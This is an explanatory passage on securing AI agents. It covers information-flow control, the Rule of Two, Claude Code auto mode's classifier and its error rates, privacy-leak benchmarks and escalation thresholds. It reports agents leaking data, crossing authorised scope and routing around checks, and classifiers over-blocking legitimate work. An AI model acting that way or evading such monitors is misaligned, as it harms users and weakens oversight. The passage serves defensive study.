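Carrying the label is difficult with a language model, because nobody can say precisely which of the documents it has read influenced a given sentence. A cautious system therefore gives the model's output the combined restrictions of everything it has read. After reading one medical letter and one email from a stranger, the agent could hardly write to anyone. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that avoids some of these restrictions by hiding data from the main model.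 It stores restricted or untrusted data under a placeholder name, which the model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. If the agent needs something from the contents, a separate model with no access to tools extracts it. The system can restrict that model's answer to yes or no, which makes it hard for an injected instruction to reach the main model.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted material. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes two models and an interpreter. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program. The other, which has no tools, extracts facts from emails and web pages. The interpreter runs the program, tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the tags at each tool call. For Nora, the program would find her free hours, compare them with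 the clinic's offers, book the first match and tell her manager when she will be away. The clinic's email can affect which slot the agent books, but it can't add a step that forwards her mailbox.

### What the protection costs in completed tasks

The standard test for these designs is AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). Losing seven percentage points seems a reasonable trade for a guarantee that does not depend on the model's judgment.

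Other tests have found a larger drop in completed tasks. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Averaged across the four environments, an ordinary agent completed about 84 per cent of tasks with no rules and 42 per cent with the rules enforced. FIDES completed 50 per cent under the rules, and no real attack succeeded. Many of the failures were tasks the rules were meant to block. Several banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Nora's agent would have the same problem if she told it to "do whatever the clinic's letter asks".

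CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it on 112 professional tasks that a lead agent divides among specialists. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests ran without CaMeL's rules about who may read what, so the drop comes from the fixed plan alone, and a real privacy boundary would probably increase it. But the split between planner and reader may not be essential. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports completion rates comparable to CaMeL's from a design that keeps a single agent loop.

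Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the guarantee does not carry over from one agent to another. Text that the first agent handles as untrusted data can reach the second as part of its instructions. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time with no protection and 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent. None succeeded once the agents passed instructions and data through separate channels. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so on this test CaMeL reduced the number of tasks the model completed without measurably improving its security. However, the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and a determined attacker would adapt.

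### The Rule of Two

Tracking labels requires changes to every tool. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers something much simpler, which a developer can apply by looking at what an agent is connected to. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

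An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or another reliable check must validate them.

Nora's agent has all three properties, since it reads the clinic's website, knows her medical details and sends messages. The simplest remedy is for Nora to approve each message before the agent sends it. Meta suggests a similar approval step for a travel assistant, and also bars the assistant from visiting web addresses it has composed, because an address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. An agent can also change which properties it has partway through a session. It could research clinics online without access to Nora's data, then lose its outside connection before it opens her records.

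The rule is a crude form of information-flow control, with one label for the whole session. It addresses only prompt injection, and Meta lists agents' own mistakes among the risks it does not cover. An agent that reads only Nora's private notes and can send email satisfies the rule but can still tell her manager about the mole.

### Claude Code's rules on sharing data

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two additions that concern data. One is a rule that auto mode's checking model should never approve exfiltration, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Because the rule applies even when the user consents, the model can no longer let a leak through by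 mistaking a vague remark for consent.

In the other addition, the system checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the agent uploads code or proposes a change to a shared project. The same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes. By default, the checking model treats only the project the user is working in as trusted, as Anthropic explained when it first described auto mode. Users can add their organisation's own services. The rules also distinguish passwords and other secrets from information that is merely confidential, and specify where each may go. They therefore cover the recipient and the type of information, which are two of Nissenbaum's five features. That may be enough for source code, but it would not protect Nora's sister.

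In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. The agent was only trying to finish its job, so a rule about where data can go is useful even without an attacker. But the block still depends on a model identifying the action as exfiltration, and an earlier version missed 5.7 per cent of synthetic attempts.

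Anthropic also commissioned an outside test of prompt injection, in which Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios 10 times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or a fraudulent payment.

| Agent | Checks on its actions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models | None | 0.09% on average |
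| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | Automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | None | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without help, so the test barely measures how much auto mode adds. The benefit of a checker is clearer for Codex, where automatic review cut successful attacks from about 137 in 720 attempts to 42. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer after the test. Zero successes in 720 attempts would normally suggest a true success rate below about 0.4 per cent, but ten runs of the same scenario provide less evidence than ten different scenarios.

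### How often agents disclose too much

Most leaks do not require an attacker. In a pilot study by Staab and colleagues, an agent asked to share volunteers' details with a food bank coordinator included one person's history of addiction recovery. Their full benchmark, PrivacyBench, has 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences, and each task can be completed without improper disclosure. Six models working without special protection leaked something in 10.5 to 31.9 per cent of tasks. These rates add up over a sequence of about six tasks, so even the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, avoided leaks in only 52.9 per cent of sequences. The worst, Kimi K2, avoided them in 13 per cent.

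*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 tasks. The share of tasks with leaks ranged from 32.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. When they ran each task five times, the best combination leaked at least once in 46 per cent of tasks. However, this was a stress test in which the researchers worded the tasks to encourage oversharing and kept only those that had already made another agent leak. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best on one benchmark and worst on the other, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often it leaks in ordinary use.

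In AgentCIScope, Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6 per cent of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, a different agent program, which suggests that the surrounding software matters as well as the model. Agents protected obvious secrets best, leaking on average 17.1 per cent of credit card details but 76.5 per cent of booking details and 84.7 per cent of personal preferences. They also breached the GDPR's general provisions on processing personal data more often than its special protections for sensitive categories such as health data. A designer with time to write only a few rules might therefore start with ordinary facts, which the models are least likely to protect on their own.

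Completing a task doesn't show that an agent has protected private information. Every combination in AgentCIScope completed at least 93 per cent of its tasks. In PrivacyBench, more than 85 per cent of leaks happened in steps where the agent did what the user wanted. Completing tasks and protecting privacy may even conflict. *CI-Work* (2026), which tested agents on office tasks, found violations in 15.8 to 50.9 per cent of cases, and the agents that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more.

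Telling the agent to respect privacy makes little difference. When Staab and colleagues added such an instruction for three models, the share of tasks without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and it fell for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their own method, PrivacyFlow, makes the agent plan each disclosure, including what the recipient already knows and could work out. It reduced the number of leaking tasks by 53 to 80 per cent, but it took about four times as long with the one model they timed, and some models completed noticeably less of their work. No code enforces the plan. It might be sensible to have a model propose the allow-sets and ordinary code apply them, although the code would then enforce the model's mistakes too.

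### Coarse labels, disputed norms and inference

Labels can block flows they should allow. Nora's calendar entry names the clinic and the reason for her visit, so its permitted readers are Nora and the clinic. The hours of her absence come from that entry and inherit its label, so the system would not send them to her manager. The developer can add an exception, a small piece of trusted code that extracts only the start and end times and gives them a wider label. Each exception needs the same care as the original rule, because a mistake in it releases data that the label protects.

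People also disagree about what is appropriate. Nora might happily tell her manager about the mole, while a colleague might not want to mention seeing a doctor at all. Guo and colleagues had a model judge each item as three people, one strict about privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned, and kept only the items on which all three agreed. This makes the benchmark fairer, but it excludes the disputed cases and relies on a model's judgments instead of real people's.

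An agent can ask the user about disputed cases, but models differ greatly in how often they do so. Under PrivacyFlow, Gemini 3.8 Flash consulted the user in 3.1 per cent of steps and GPT-5.4 in 89.4 per cent. If GPT-5.4's approved requests count as successes, the share of sequences it completed acceptably rises from 69.9 to 98.2 per cent, but another model played the user and accepted most of what it was shown. A real user might soon tire of the questions, and Nora can't consent on her sister's behalf.

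The hardest leaks to prevent are those in which the recipient infers something the agent never sent. One absence on a Tuesday afternoon reveals little, but the same absence every three weeks for six months suggests a course of treatment. In the pilot by Staab and colleagues, a meeting agenda revealed a confidential audit to the manager under review by mentioning "remediation actions" and deviations from a procedure. Labeling the audit file would not have prevented this leak if the agent had written the agenda from other material.

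An agent's actions can also reveal what it has read. If Nora's agent books a cancer specialist only when a test result is positive, anyone who sees the booking can guess the result. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES restricts the copying of data but not this kind of inference. A stricter standard, called non-interference, would prevent it by requiring that private data not affect anything an outsider can observe. Costa and colleagues judged that standard too restrictive to be practical. Under it, once Nora's agent had read her medical letters, it could not write to her manager at all, even about an unrelated meeting.

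## How much legitimate work do guardrails block?

Almost any guardrail can catch more harm if it also blocks more legitimate work, so the share of harm it catches means little without its false-positive rate. Few companies publish both figures, but Anthropic did in March 2026 for auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which a second model reviews risky actions in place of the user.

### How auto mode decides

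Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. The agent first reads some files, which needs no review because a fixed list allows tools that cannot change anything. The user's own permission rules also apply at this point. When the agent then edits code inside the project, those edits also skip review, because the developer can inspect them and undo them through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each action, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

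The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model receives the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so only a small share need the slower reasoning.

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, and it can release them. Adding this stage can therefore only reduce false positives and only increase misses.

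### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations because they can include persuasive excuses for bad actions, such as a claim that the user implicitly approved a deletion earlier. It also removes tool results because they may contain prompt injections. The danger is usually still visible in the tool calls. If a planted note tells the agent to send passwords to a website, the classifier doesn't receive the note, but it does receive the tool call that would send the passwords, which the user never asked the agent to do.

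Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When it received the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a test set of overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for because its input did not include the request.

According to *Permission modes*, Anthropic's current Claude Code documentation, the classifier now also reads the project's file of standing instructions. Before running a command that could discard unsaved changes, Claude Code checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier, since the command is harmless if there are none.

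### The published error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or a later review had flagged, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
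| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces wrongful blocks from 850 to 40 in every 10,000 ordinary actions, but it also raises the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

The 17 per cent figure is imprecise because it represents about 9 misses in 52 cases, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 9 to 30 per cent. The 0.4 per cent figure is based on far more actions, but they all come from the company that wrote the rules. At another company, the classifier might mistake more internal servers for outside ones and block more routine uploads.

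Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier against synthetic attacks supplied by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of attacks the classifier missed had fallen from 12 to 7 per cent. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught. The announcement gives no new false-positive rate, so some of the improvement may have come from blocking more actions overall, including legitimate ones.

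### Why most blocks can be wrong

A false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent does not mean that 99.6 per cent of blocks are right. That depends on the base rate, which is how common dangerous actions are in the first place:

Share of blocks that are right = dangerous actions blocked ÷ all actions blocked

Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. With both stages, the classifier stops about 8 of them and misses 2. It also wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of the 9,990 ordinary actions, or about 40, so only about one block in six is correct. The first stage alone would stop 9 dangerous actions but wrongly block about 850 ordinary ones, and only about one block in ninety would be correct.

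The table shows how the result changes with other invented base rates.

| Check | Dangerous actions per 10,000 | Dangerous actions blocked | Ordinary actions blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |
| Both stages | 10 | 8 | 40 | 17% |
| Both stages | 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |
| First stage alone | 10 | 9 | 849 | 1% |

A classifier may be useful even if it makes five wrong blocks for every right one. In 10,000 actions, stopping 8 dangerous ones could justify 40 needless blocks, especially if one of the 8 would have deleted a production database. If nearly every block is right, either dangerous actions are common or the classifier may be catching only the obvious ones.

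A refusal rate also depends on which actions are counted. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, runs most commands in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach. A separate agent reviews requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. The reviewer refused 7, which is about 1 per cent of the reviewed actions but 0.07 per cent of all actions. Neither figure is a false-positive rate, because some of the refusals were presumably right.

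### What a wrong block costs

How much a false positive disrupts work depends on whether the agent can continue after the block. Suppose a session includes 200 ordinary actions that reach the classifier, and each has an independent 0.4 per cent chance of being wrongly blocked. About 55 per cent of such sessions would have at least one wrongful block. If every block ended the session, auto mode would be impractical for long tasks.

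When a guardrail blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent tries another way. A wrong block therefore usually leads to one retry. In OpenAI's snapshot, Codex found a safer route after 4 of the 7 refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. With manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 requests.

When Claude Code blocks an action, it now usually gives the agent only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", so the agent may have to work out what to change. A person takes over after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. At a wrongful-block rate of 0.4 per cent, wrongful blocks alone would reach the limit of 20 after about 5,000 checked actions. At the first stage's rate of 8.5 per cent, they would reach it after about 235, and users would often be interrupted needlessly.

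Wrongful blocks probably come in clusters. If they were independent, three in a row would almost never happen, but a classifier with no record that a storage server belongs to the company may block every attempt to use it. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. Anthropic says an administrator can list the code repositories, storage and web domains that the organisation trusts, which stops the classifier from blocking routine operations there.

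Users can also clear a single block, but they have to be specific. To allow a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, the user must name the branch and not just say "you can force-push." The approval normally covers only that one action. This strictness is sensible because the classifier tends to mistake vague remarks for consent, but it also makes wrongful blocks harder to undo.

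In March 2026, if no one was present to ask, Claude Code ended the run once it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. A false positive is therefore less likely to end an overnight job, but an agent that keeps testing the boundary also gets more attempts.

Counting refusals doesn't show how many were wrong. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, a business software company, have included a refusal since mid-May 2026. Gusto's team took this as evidence that the classifier was useful. But a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of safe actions would also refuse something in about 10 per cent of sessions if each had about 26 checked actions, even if the agent never tried anything dangerous. To estimate how many refusals were wrong, someone would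 have to review a sample of them, as the invented retailer did with its refunds.

### Users who turn the checks off

If a guardrail interrupts people too often, they may remove it. As of June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off. In the command-line version, 49.5 per cent of active users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

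Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allowed any shell command and another 43 per cent allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run whatever program the agent writes. These may be percentages of all users or only of those who had written rules. Even in the second case, about a quarter of all users had removed most of the protection.

Trębacz and colleagues found the same habits at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". One user's settings always allowed a command that started another copy of Codex with its protections off.

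These users were mostly avoiding the frequent approval prompts that auto mode is meant to replace, so the figures do not measure how people respond to a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent. They do show why a stricter check can protect fewer people. Suppose a check catches 95 per cent of dangerous actions, but a quarter of users turn it off. If dangerous actions are equally common among all users, it catches about 71 per cent of them overall. A looser check that catches 83 per cent would catch more overall if everyone left it on.

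Auto mode also suspends the broadest rules until the user leaves it, because commands that matched them would otherwise bypass the classifier. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a project's tests, stay in force.

Some people leave auto mode because they want more control. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, checks each tool call by hand when he works on production systems. Anthropic recommends this for high-stakes changes, although in its experiment auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did.

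### An independent test with much worse results

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose limits were not. Each asked the agent to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81 per cent of the unauthorised ones (95 per cent confidence interval: 73.8 to 87.4 per cent).

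The test also found many more false positives than Anthropic did. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the study's counts.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | 27 | 115 | 19.0% |
| Authorised actions | 22 | 89 | 19.8% |

On these requests, auto mode was about as likely to block an authorised action as an unauthorised one. More than half of its blocks were correct, but blocking at random would have done about as well, because 56 per cent of the actions were unauthorised.

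Part of the gap between these results and Anthropic's comes from actions that the classifier never checked. When the expected command was missing, the agent often got the same result by editing the project's files directly, which auto mode allows without review. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions. Auto mode was designed on the assumption that dangerous actions go through the shell, which was often false here. But even among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3 per cent of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 31.9 per cent of the authorised ones.

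The choice of requests probably explains most of the remaining difference. Anthropic measured false positives on its employees' everyday work, where most actions are plainly harmless. Ji and colleagues ran a stress test that deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, such as one user's stale files next to a colleague's. Their 81 per cent and Anthropic's 17 per cent can therefore both be accurate. Users who write precise requests should expect results closer to Anthropic's, but a request to "clean up the old stuff" on a shared system might produce results closer to the stress test's.

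Vague requests also make harmful actions more common. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested several coding agents on deliberately underspecified tasks and found that they crossed at least one boundary in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs. This workload is very different from the one in the illustration, where 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous.

### Telling the classifier what is allowed

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 requests on newer software. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions (54 per cent) and wrongly blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones (37 per cent). The team then examined why the classifiers in three products had failed. Of 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. For example, the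 benchmark's answer key might allow only the user's own files to be deleted, but the classifier would not have been given that rule.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, naming whose objects the agent could change, in which environment and for which part of the software. They resubmitted the same recorded actions to each classifier, with and without that sentence.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | Wrongful blocks, original request | Wrongful blocks, scope stated |
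|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which moving a threshold could not have achieved. The earlier check of the shoe size in the basket offered the same kind of improvement. When the agents themselves received the extra sentence and repeated the tasks, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. The share of tasks that Claude Code finished correctly rose from 25 to 94 per cent.

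These results are a best case because the added sentences came from the answer key and were complete, whereas real users forget conditions. The samples are also small, and Claude Code's classifier was inconsistent. It was given the same 24 unauthorised actions with the original requests three times, and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

Stating the scope also can't help if the classifier doesn't know what an action affects. A command to cancel job 4127 doesn't show who owns the job. In a separate test with nine models, checkers that knew the rule missed 60 per cent of unauthorised job cancellations when they could not read tool results, and 4 per cent when they could. Withholding tool results protects auto mode from planted instructions, but in cases like this it also removes evidence the classifier needs. Claude Code could look up the job's owner itself and pass only that fact to the classifier,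 as it already does for unsaved changes.

When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's usual classifier with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24. But Opus 5.5 had refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal to answer as a block. In another set of 224 authorised actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134. Blocking when a check fails is the safe choice for a single action, but it blocks a lot of ordinary work if the check fails often.

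### Checking what a command does

The text of a command can also be misleading. "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but it runs whatever instructions the project contains, and in another project those instructions could delete the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 102 dangerous tasks of this kind with a harmless version that has the same request and command and differs only in the code the command runs.

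When auto mode was tested with models from two other companies, one as the agent and one as the classifier, it blocked the needed command in only 3.9 per cent of the harmless tasks. But 62.7 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, so the false-positive rate was low mostly because auto mode blocked very little.

The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and reports what changed to a checking model. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why. Without the report, the same checking model blocked 61.8 per cent of harmless tasks, and 17.6 per cent of dangerous tasks ended in harm. With the report, these figures fell to 1.0 and 7.8 per cent. In one task, a command to update a database also deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and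 Caper blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

Caper does a trial run of each command in isolation, which added about half a second to approved commands and a second and a half to blocked ones. It cannot undo effects outside the machine, such as an email or a payment, so it cuts off outside network access during the trial run. A developer could use Caper for file changes and rely on other checks for actions that affect anything outside the machine.

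### Wrongly declined cards

Banks have faced this problem for much longer. They decline card payments that look fraudulent, and many of those payments are genuine. About 15 per cent of US cardholders had at least one payment wrongly declined in a single year, according to a 2015 report by Javelin Strategy & Research. Digital Transactions' *Lost Sales From Unfounded Rejections Dwarfs Actual Fraud Losses, Report Says* cites Javelin's estimate that these declines cost shops $118 billion in sales, while actual card fraud came to $9 billion. Datos Insights' *The Smart Approval Advantage* (2026) put the worldwide cost of false declines at $213 billion in 2025.

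The comparison with fraud is somewhat unfair to the banks. A shop that loses a sale loses its profit on the goods, not the full price, and the $9 billion doesn't account for the fraud that the declines prevented. But the figures suggest that a guardrail can do a lot of damage that isn't included in its count of losses prevented.

Banks have little reason to count that damage because most of it falls on others. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) assumes that a card issuer refunds the full amount of any fraud it misses. If the issuer declines a genuine payment, it loses only its 1.75 per cent fee, and only in the half of cases where the customer does not use the card after all. On a €100 purchase, a missed fraud costs the issuer €100, and a false positive costs it about 88 cents on average. On these assumptions, the issuer could decline 114 genuine payments to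 stop one fraud of the same size and still save slightly more than it lost, while shops would lose many of the sales.

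## At what level of confidence should an agent stop and ask?

A developer can calculate a confidence threshold for each action an agent proposes by comparing the harm of letting a mistake through with the harm of stopping unnecessarily. Card issuers make a similar comparison for each payment.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the agent is right with probability p. A correct action costs nothing and a wrong one costs c_w, so acting costs (1 − p)c_w on average. Asking costs c_l, the price of the reviewer's time, whatever the answer turns out to be. Acting is cheaper when

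(1 − p)c_w < c_l

so the agent should ask when

p < 1 − c_l/c_w

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of an error to the cost of a review. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75 per cent. If an error costs less than a review, the threshold is below zero and the agent should never ask.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give this rule for language-model agents. Their first theorem shows that its threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost if the agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated. With a lower threshold, the agent acts in some cases where asking has a lower expected cost, and with a higher one it asks in some cases where acting does. Calibration matters because an agent that overstates its confidence by five percentage points and has a threshold of 99 per cent will act whenever it has at least a 94 per cent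 chance of being right.

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out this rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. Chow let the machine reject a character it could not read reliably and send it to a second scan or to a person. He assigned penalties to errors, rejections and correct readings. When correct readings carry no penalty and all errors carry the same one, his rule for rejection is the formula above. Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprints Chow's 1957 paper and its 1970 sequel.

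Two further results from the 1970 paper apply to agents. First, if an agent acts only when it is at least 75 per cent sure, at most 25 per cent of its actions will be wrong, and usually far fewer, because most will be well above the threshold. Second, reviewers will find an error in one borderline case in four if the threshold is 75 per cent, but in only one in a hundred if it is 99 per cent. When errors are serious, even the best threshold is high enough that reviewers will see many correct actions.

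### A refund agent with a $5 review

If the invented retailer pays $5 for each refund review and the reviewer is always right, the confidence threshold for stopping to ask depends on how much a mistake would cost.

| Action | Cost if wrong | Threshold | Expected loss if the agent acts when 97% sure | Cheaper choice at 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small refund | $20 | 75% | $0.60 | Act |
| Refund on an expensive coat | $500 | 99% | $15 | Ask |
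| Batch of refunds after a product recall | $50,000 | 99.99% | $1,500 | Ask |

A single threshold for all three would be wrong. If the retailer used 99 per cent everywhere, an agent that was 90 per cent sure of a small refund would trigger a $5 review to avoid an expected loss of $2. If it used 75 per cent everywhere, an agent that was 80 per cent sure of the batch would accept an expected loss of $10,000 to avoid a $5 review. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the general version of Chow's rule, in which each case has its own cost of rejection and so its own threshold. To set the threshold for a refund, software can start from the amount in the tool call.

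The rule depends on the cost estimates, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that such costs are usually unknown in practice. A mistaken $20 refund might cost the retailer $400 if it leads to a long dispute, which would raise the threshold from 75 to 98.75 per cent. A bad estimate does harm only if the agent's confidence falls between the two thresholds. The retailer can calculate one threshold from its lowest plausible cost and another from its highest, then count the past refunds for which the agent's confidence fell between them. If there are only a few, a better estimate isn't worth much.

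The confidence estimate doesn't have to be exact either, as long as it falls on the correct side of the threshold. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a threshold of 80 per cent leads to the same decision whether the true probability is 88 or 96 per cent.

### Models that choose their own threshold

If nobody sets a threshold, the model still has to decide when to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds eight models used. The models predicted things such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each case came with a hint giving the accuracy of a simple prediction rule, such as 91 per cent, and the model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate the case.

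The researchers estimated that GPT-5-mini would escalate half the time when its accuracy was 53 per cent, and the smaller GPT-5-nano when its accuracy was 91 per cent. For Llama 3.3 70B the estimate was above 100 per cent, meaning that the fitted line had the model escalating more than half its decisions even when it was certain to be right. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026, but the spread is a good reason to test a model before relying on its judgment about when to ask.

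Telling models how bad an error was compared with escalating helped some more than others. The researchers told Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad, which makes 75 per cent the right confidence threshold. Its share of correct choices rose only from 62.0 to 63.9 per cent. When it could also reason at length before answering, the share reached 78.8 per cent. The same two changes raised GPT-5-mini's share from 64.7 to 87.1 per cent. After further training on worked examples of the calculation, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly almost every time, but when it wasn't given an accuracy figure, it made one up and its share of correct choices fell to about 84 per cent.

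Comparing p with the threshold takes one line of ordinary code. It therefore seems sensible to use the model, at most, to estimate p, and to have the enforcement point look up the costs and make the comparison.

### When the reviewer can be wrong

The basic formula treats a review as a guarantee. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops that assumption for an agent that hands its task to a stronger model, and the arithmetic is the same for a person. If the reviewer is right with probability q, asking costs c_l plus an expected (1 − q)c_w for the reviewer's own errors. The agent should then ask when

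p < q − c_l/c_w

If the reviewer is right 95 per cent of the time, the threshold for a $500 error falls from 99 to 94 per cent, and the threshold for a $50,000 error is just under 95 per cent. An agent that is 96 per cent sure gains nothing by handing over the decision, however high the stakes, because the reviewer is right less often.

This version assumes that the reviewer decides the case afresh. A reviewer who only approves or refuses the agent's proposed refund may instead keep the correct ones and catch some of the errors. If the reviewer catches 80 per cent of errors and never spoils a correct action, review saves only 80 per cent of the expected loss from a $500 mistake, and the threshold is 1 − 5/400, or 98.75 per cent. The retailer therefore needs to know whether its reviewers decide cases afresh or check the agent's proposals, as well as how often they are right.

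Reviewers are also better at some cases than others. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) introduced learning to defer, in which a system uses the decision-maker's record as well as its own to learn when to hand over a case. In its tests, this was more accurate than plain rejection at every rate of deferral. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) develops a training method for when the expert can be wrong. In one common version, described in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), deferring is penalized only when the expert makes a mistake, so the system should defer whenever the expert is more likely than the system to be right.

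The retailer's support worker might be better than the agent at judging a photograph of a torn coat but worse at adding up five partial refunds. If the agent is 90 per cent sure in both cases, it should ask about the photograph and do the sum itself.

### When errors have different prices

An agent that handles refund requests can make two kinds of error, and they rarely cost the same. Suppose that paying an invalid $60 claim costs the retailer $60, while refusing a valid one costs $200 in complaints and lost business. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, shows that unequal error costs lead to two thresholds. If a human review costs $5, the agent should pay only when it is more than 91.7 per cent sure that the claim is valid, and refuse only when it is more than 97.5 per cent sure that the claim is invalid. It should send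 all other claims to a person.

The same error can also vary in cost. If 99 in 100 mistaken refunds cost $20 each but the hundredth exposes a fraud ring's method and costs $10,000, the average cost is about $120. The threshold should then be about 96 per cent, rather than the 75 per cent calculated from the typical $20 error.

### When reviewers run out of time

The formula would send every case below the threshold to a person, even if nobody is free. Chow's 1957 paper also covers a machine that may reject only a fixed share of characters. Such a machine makes the fewest errors by rejecting the characters it classifies with the lowest confidence, so the threshold is the confidence level at which that share is used up.

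Suppose the retailer's agent proposes 1,000 refunds a day, and an error in any of them would cost $500.

| Agent's confidence | Refunds a day |
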